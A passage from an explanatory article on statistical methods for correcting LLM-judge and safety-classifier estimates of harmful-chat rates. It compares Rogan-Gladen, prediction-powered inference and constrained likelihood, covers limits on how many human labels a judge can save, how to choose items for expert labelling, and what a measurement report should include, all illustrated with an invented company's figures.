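ρ² depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. If 20% of the traffic were harmful and recall and specificity stayed the same, ρ² would be 0.52 and the variance would fall by about half. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that rule, the same classifier is worth using at a prevalence of 20% but not at 1%.

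The sample also has to be large enough to estimate λ. Arawjo describes a way to stabilise λ when labels are scarce, and his software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare harm, because at a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 15 chats has an 86% chance of containing no harmful ones.

### Comparing the corrections

The following figures assume 2,000 expert labels on randomly chosen chats and unlimited unlabelled traffic:

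| Method | Variance compared with human labels alone | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 0.22 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.9 | 0.70 points |
| Plain PPI | 5.0 | 0.50 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.91 | 0.21 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this order holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts. In large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and no standard method has a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. *Maximum likelihood*, which finds the prevalence, recall and specificity that make all the observed verdicts most probable, has the same variance as tuned PPI. A single multiplier may not be enough for graders that give scores on a longer scale. For these, the paper recommends estimating the average human score for each machine score, which gave the narrowest intervals in its simulations.

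The paper also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using people's votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 matches for each pair. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI. The usual formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges, whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little.

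These comparisons assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items of interest. In the company's enriched test, the human rate is 20% and the machine rate is 19.1%, so PPI would add 0.9 points to the 5.7% and report a prevalence of 6.6%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays accurate when only the prevalence differs between the labelled items and the rest, because it uses only recall and specificity from the labelled items. The two papers' advice is therefore compatible. A company with a random sample of its traffic should use tuned PPI, while one with only an enriched or older labelled set can use Rogan-Gladen if the error rates measured on that set also hold for its traffic.

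Using one set of judge error rates to correct every model's score can widen a false gap between models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose chatbots A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly. A judge passes 90% of both chatbots' correct answers, but it passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 35% of B's. The raw pass rates are 62% for A and 68% for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 60% and 68.6%. The false gap grows from 6 points to 8.6 because the correction divides it by *J*, which is 0.7 for A.

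In Fiedler's simulations, a judge had a *J* of 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on the other. When this difference was largest, the shared correction was more biased than the raw comparison and its intervals had worse coverage. He also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. In mathematics, the judge's *J* was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, a difference that could be due to chance. In biology, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one of the two subjects, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

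Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates. If the interval for the difference in *J* excludes zero, sharing is indefensible, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove sharing is safe. This check uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save. Even without sharing, a correction may not be worth making. On traffic that was 20% harmful, the Rogan-Gladen correction would remove a 0.9-point bias from the company's flagged rate but add a standard error of about 0.9 points.

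### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

When there are few labels, maximum likelihood can settle on implausible values for recall and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes *constrained maximum likelihood*, which allows only values within limits estimated from the labelled sample:

1. For recall, count the harmful items that the judge flagged and missed. Combine these counts with a flat prior, which treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, and take the middle 75% of the resulting distribution.
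2. Do the same for the false-alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity.
3. Find the prevalence, recall and false-alarm rate that best fit the human labels and the machine verdicts together, without leaving those two ranges.

Suppose the company's random sample of 2,000 chats contains 20 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 15 of those and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones. The method would put recall between about 62% and 83%, and the false-alarm rate between about 4.5% and 5.6%.

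Narrow limits reduce variance, but they introduce a bias if they exclude the true values. The paper shows that when the limits fix both rates at single values, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has (1 − θ)/θ times the effect of an equal mistake in recall. At a prevalence θ of 1%, the effect is 99 times as large, for the same reason that specificity dominated the Rogan-Gladen interval. More data won't remove this bias, so with enough data, a method with wrong fixed values does worse than one with no limits.

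The researchers tested the version with ranges on toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe replies. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. A version that grouped the items by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when labels were scarce. However, the method uses the same human labels to set the limits and make the estimate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover.

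### How many labels a judge can save

Adding a judge's verdicts to human labels can at best reduce the variance of the estimated rate to 1 − ρ² times its value with the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The judge can therefore make those labels count for at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times their number. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen items, no unbiased method using only the human and machine verdicts can exceed this limit, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

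They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

Suppose a chatbot gives safe replies 90% of the time and a judge agrees with human labels 90% of the time. If the judge passes every reply, its verdicts provide no information and save no human labels. If it catches every unsafe reply and its only mistakes are false alarms, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label counts for 1.8. An evaluator who knows only that agreement is 90% can't tell which case applies.

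The limit also applies to the company's traffic if each harmless chat counts as a success. The condition holds because the classifier is right on 94.8% of chats, which is less than the 99% that are harmless, and each label counts for only 1.1 labels. If 20% of chats were harmful, the classifier would be right on 91% of chats, more than the 80% that would be harmless. The condition would then fail, and each label would count for slightly more than two.

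More generally, if a judge makes a fraction ε of the mistakes that the evaluated model makes, the limit is 2 ÷ ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label count for up to four. Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, using GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, and on chatbot conversations judged by GPT-4. The factor exceeded two only when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. All these models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. The limit depends on whether judging is easier than the task itself.

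The Rogan-Gladen correction can do worse than human labels alone, and Lee and colleagues examine when it helps. If a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to help when half of the items are positive, and about 99% when only 1% are. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested met this condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

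The correction is also needed when agreement is high. An agreement of 95% still allows a bias of 5 points in either direction, so a judge could score two equally good models 10 points apart. Arawjo found that when researchers run significance tests on raw judge scores from numeric scales, the risk of a false finding is often highest at "almost perfect" agreement. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

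### Using the machine to choose the labels

*Metric Match* (2026) notes that choosing which items to label also reduces variance. For the invented company, this works much better than correcting afterwards. If the experts replace the random sample of 2,000 with 575 randomly chosen flagged chats and 1,425 randomly chosen unflagged ones, suitably weighted, the standard error falls from 0.22 points to 0.15. The 2,000 labels then give the same precision as nearly 4,400 random ones, compared with 2,200 for tuned PPI.

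This exceeds Dorner and colleagues' limit of a factor of two, which applies only to items drawn uniformly at random. They suggest stratified sampling as one way around it. A company that estimates several rates can apply the same idea when dividing labels among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that in tuned PPI, the uncertainty from the labelled sample depends on how much the difference between the human score and λ times the machine score varies. Rates for which this difference varies most should get more of the labels.

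Choosing labels to improve verdicts on individual items is a different task. A common approach is to send experts the items on which the judge's prediction is closest to an even split. But an even prediction may reflect the judge's uncertainty about how people would vote, or it may correctly predict that they would disagree. More labels help only in the first case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two. An LLM judge predicts how the whole pool of experts would divide, and a regression on existing labels estimates how many labels that prediction is worth. Adding the labels already collected gives the total evidence on the item. The uncertainty about the next label then splits into expected disagreement among experts and ignorance about how they divide:

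total uncertainty = expected disagreement + expected information from one more label

Suppose a judge predicts an even split of labels on each of two chats, and each prediction counts as much as five labels. The company has no labels for the first chat and ten for the second, divided 5 to 5. The estimate for both chats is an even split, but it rests on the equivalent of 5 labels for the first and 15 for the second. Under the model, one more label reduces the expected squared error about seven times as much on the first chat as on the second.

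Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, whose biases a judge had to predict from written descriptions of varying detail. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias.

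The test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Lail revealed between 0 and 10 labels per pair, then used different rules to select a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares of each answer:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
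| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty, though the advantage disappeared with smaller budgets. But choosing the least-labelled pairs did about as well, because the regression valued the judge's predictions at about five labels on nearly every pair, so its ranking mostly followed the number of labels. The experiment therefore supports choosing pairs by label count, but it doesn't show that the regression can identify unfamiliar items in real data. Lail says that a decisive test needs items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, with many human labels for each, and that no public dataset offers both.

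For now, a company can start with the chats that have the fewest labels, which requires no model. If every chat has one label, this rule can't rank them, and the company can choose at random instead. It should leave the targeted labels out of its estimate of the overall rate unless it knows each chat's chance of selection.

### From the largest component to the next purchase

The earlier measurements tell the company which source of error is largest. Each source calls for a different purchase:

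| Largest component | Evidence for it | Next purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in which items the test contains | The interval is wide even with reliable labels and a fixed judge | More items, especially from the group that adds the most variance |
| Random slips by labellers | Labellers change their own verdicts on a second reading | More labels per item, starting with the least-labelled |
| Systematic label errors | An audit finds wrong labels concentrated on one kind of item | Expert adjudication, followed by clearer instructions |
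| Differences between judges | Judges' averages differ in a crossed pilot | More judges, preferably with different mistakes |
| Too few training examples | The error is still falling as the training set grows | More training data, especially of the kinds that go wrong |
| The model's own limits | A stronger model does better with the same data and inputs | Another model |

Training data, a new model and better training labels improve the classifier's verdicts. The other purchases, including better test labels, improve only the reported figure. Before buying anything, the company should check the threshold and the classifier's input, since problems there may be fixable without new labels.

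More judges add little if their errors are correlated, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also argues. No purchase in the table removes genuine disagreement among competent people, which is for the policy owner to resolve.

The largest component of the error isn't always the best one to reduce first, because some components cost more to reduce than others. According to the invented learning curve, adding 10,800 training chats would lower the classifier's error by 1.0 point. Having experts correct the labels on the existing 3,600 chats would lower it by the same amount with a third as many chats to read, so it is the better purchase unless experts cost more than three times as much per chat as ordinary labellers. The experts should start with the chats about medicine doses, which contain most of the wrong labels, and the company should measure the components again afterwards.

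### What a report should contain

A reader can check a breakdown only with the counts behind it. For the corrected prevalence, three are enough: the classifier flagged 5,706 of 100,000 traffic chats, 302 of 400 harmful test chats, and 80 of 1,600 harmless ones. From these, anyone can recalculate the 1.0% and its interval. A full report should include:

- **The target.** The version of the policy or rubric, who settles disputes, and whether the correct verdict is a ruling, a majority view or a distribution of opinion.
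- **The items.** Where they came from, when, how the testers selected them, each group's chance of selection, the number of users or source texts, and the prevalence in both the test and the traffic.
- **The labels.** How many people labelled each item, how often they disagreed, and how many agreements and disagreements experts reread, with the errors found in each.
- **The verdicts.** The full confusion table for each important group, the threshold, and the treatment of missing or unreadable verdicts.
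- **The judge.** The exact model, prompt, temperature and number of runs, along with the variance components and the design of the pilot that produced them.
- **The correction.** The raw and corrected rates, the method, and the sources of uncertainty that the interval includes. Fiedler's advice is to add *J* with its interval and, when comparing models, the difference in *J* between them.
- **The shares.** The error for every combination of fixes, the number of training runs behind each, the interactions, and the part of the error that no fix removed.

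Companies that can't publish the chats can still publish all of these counts. A report should include the raw rate beside the corrected one, even when the raw rate is badly biased, so that a reader who doubts the measured specificity can redo the correction with another value.
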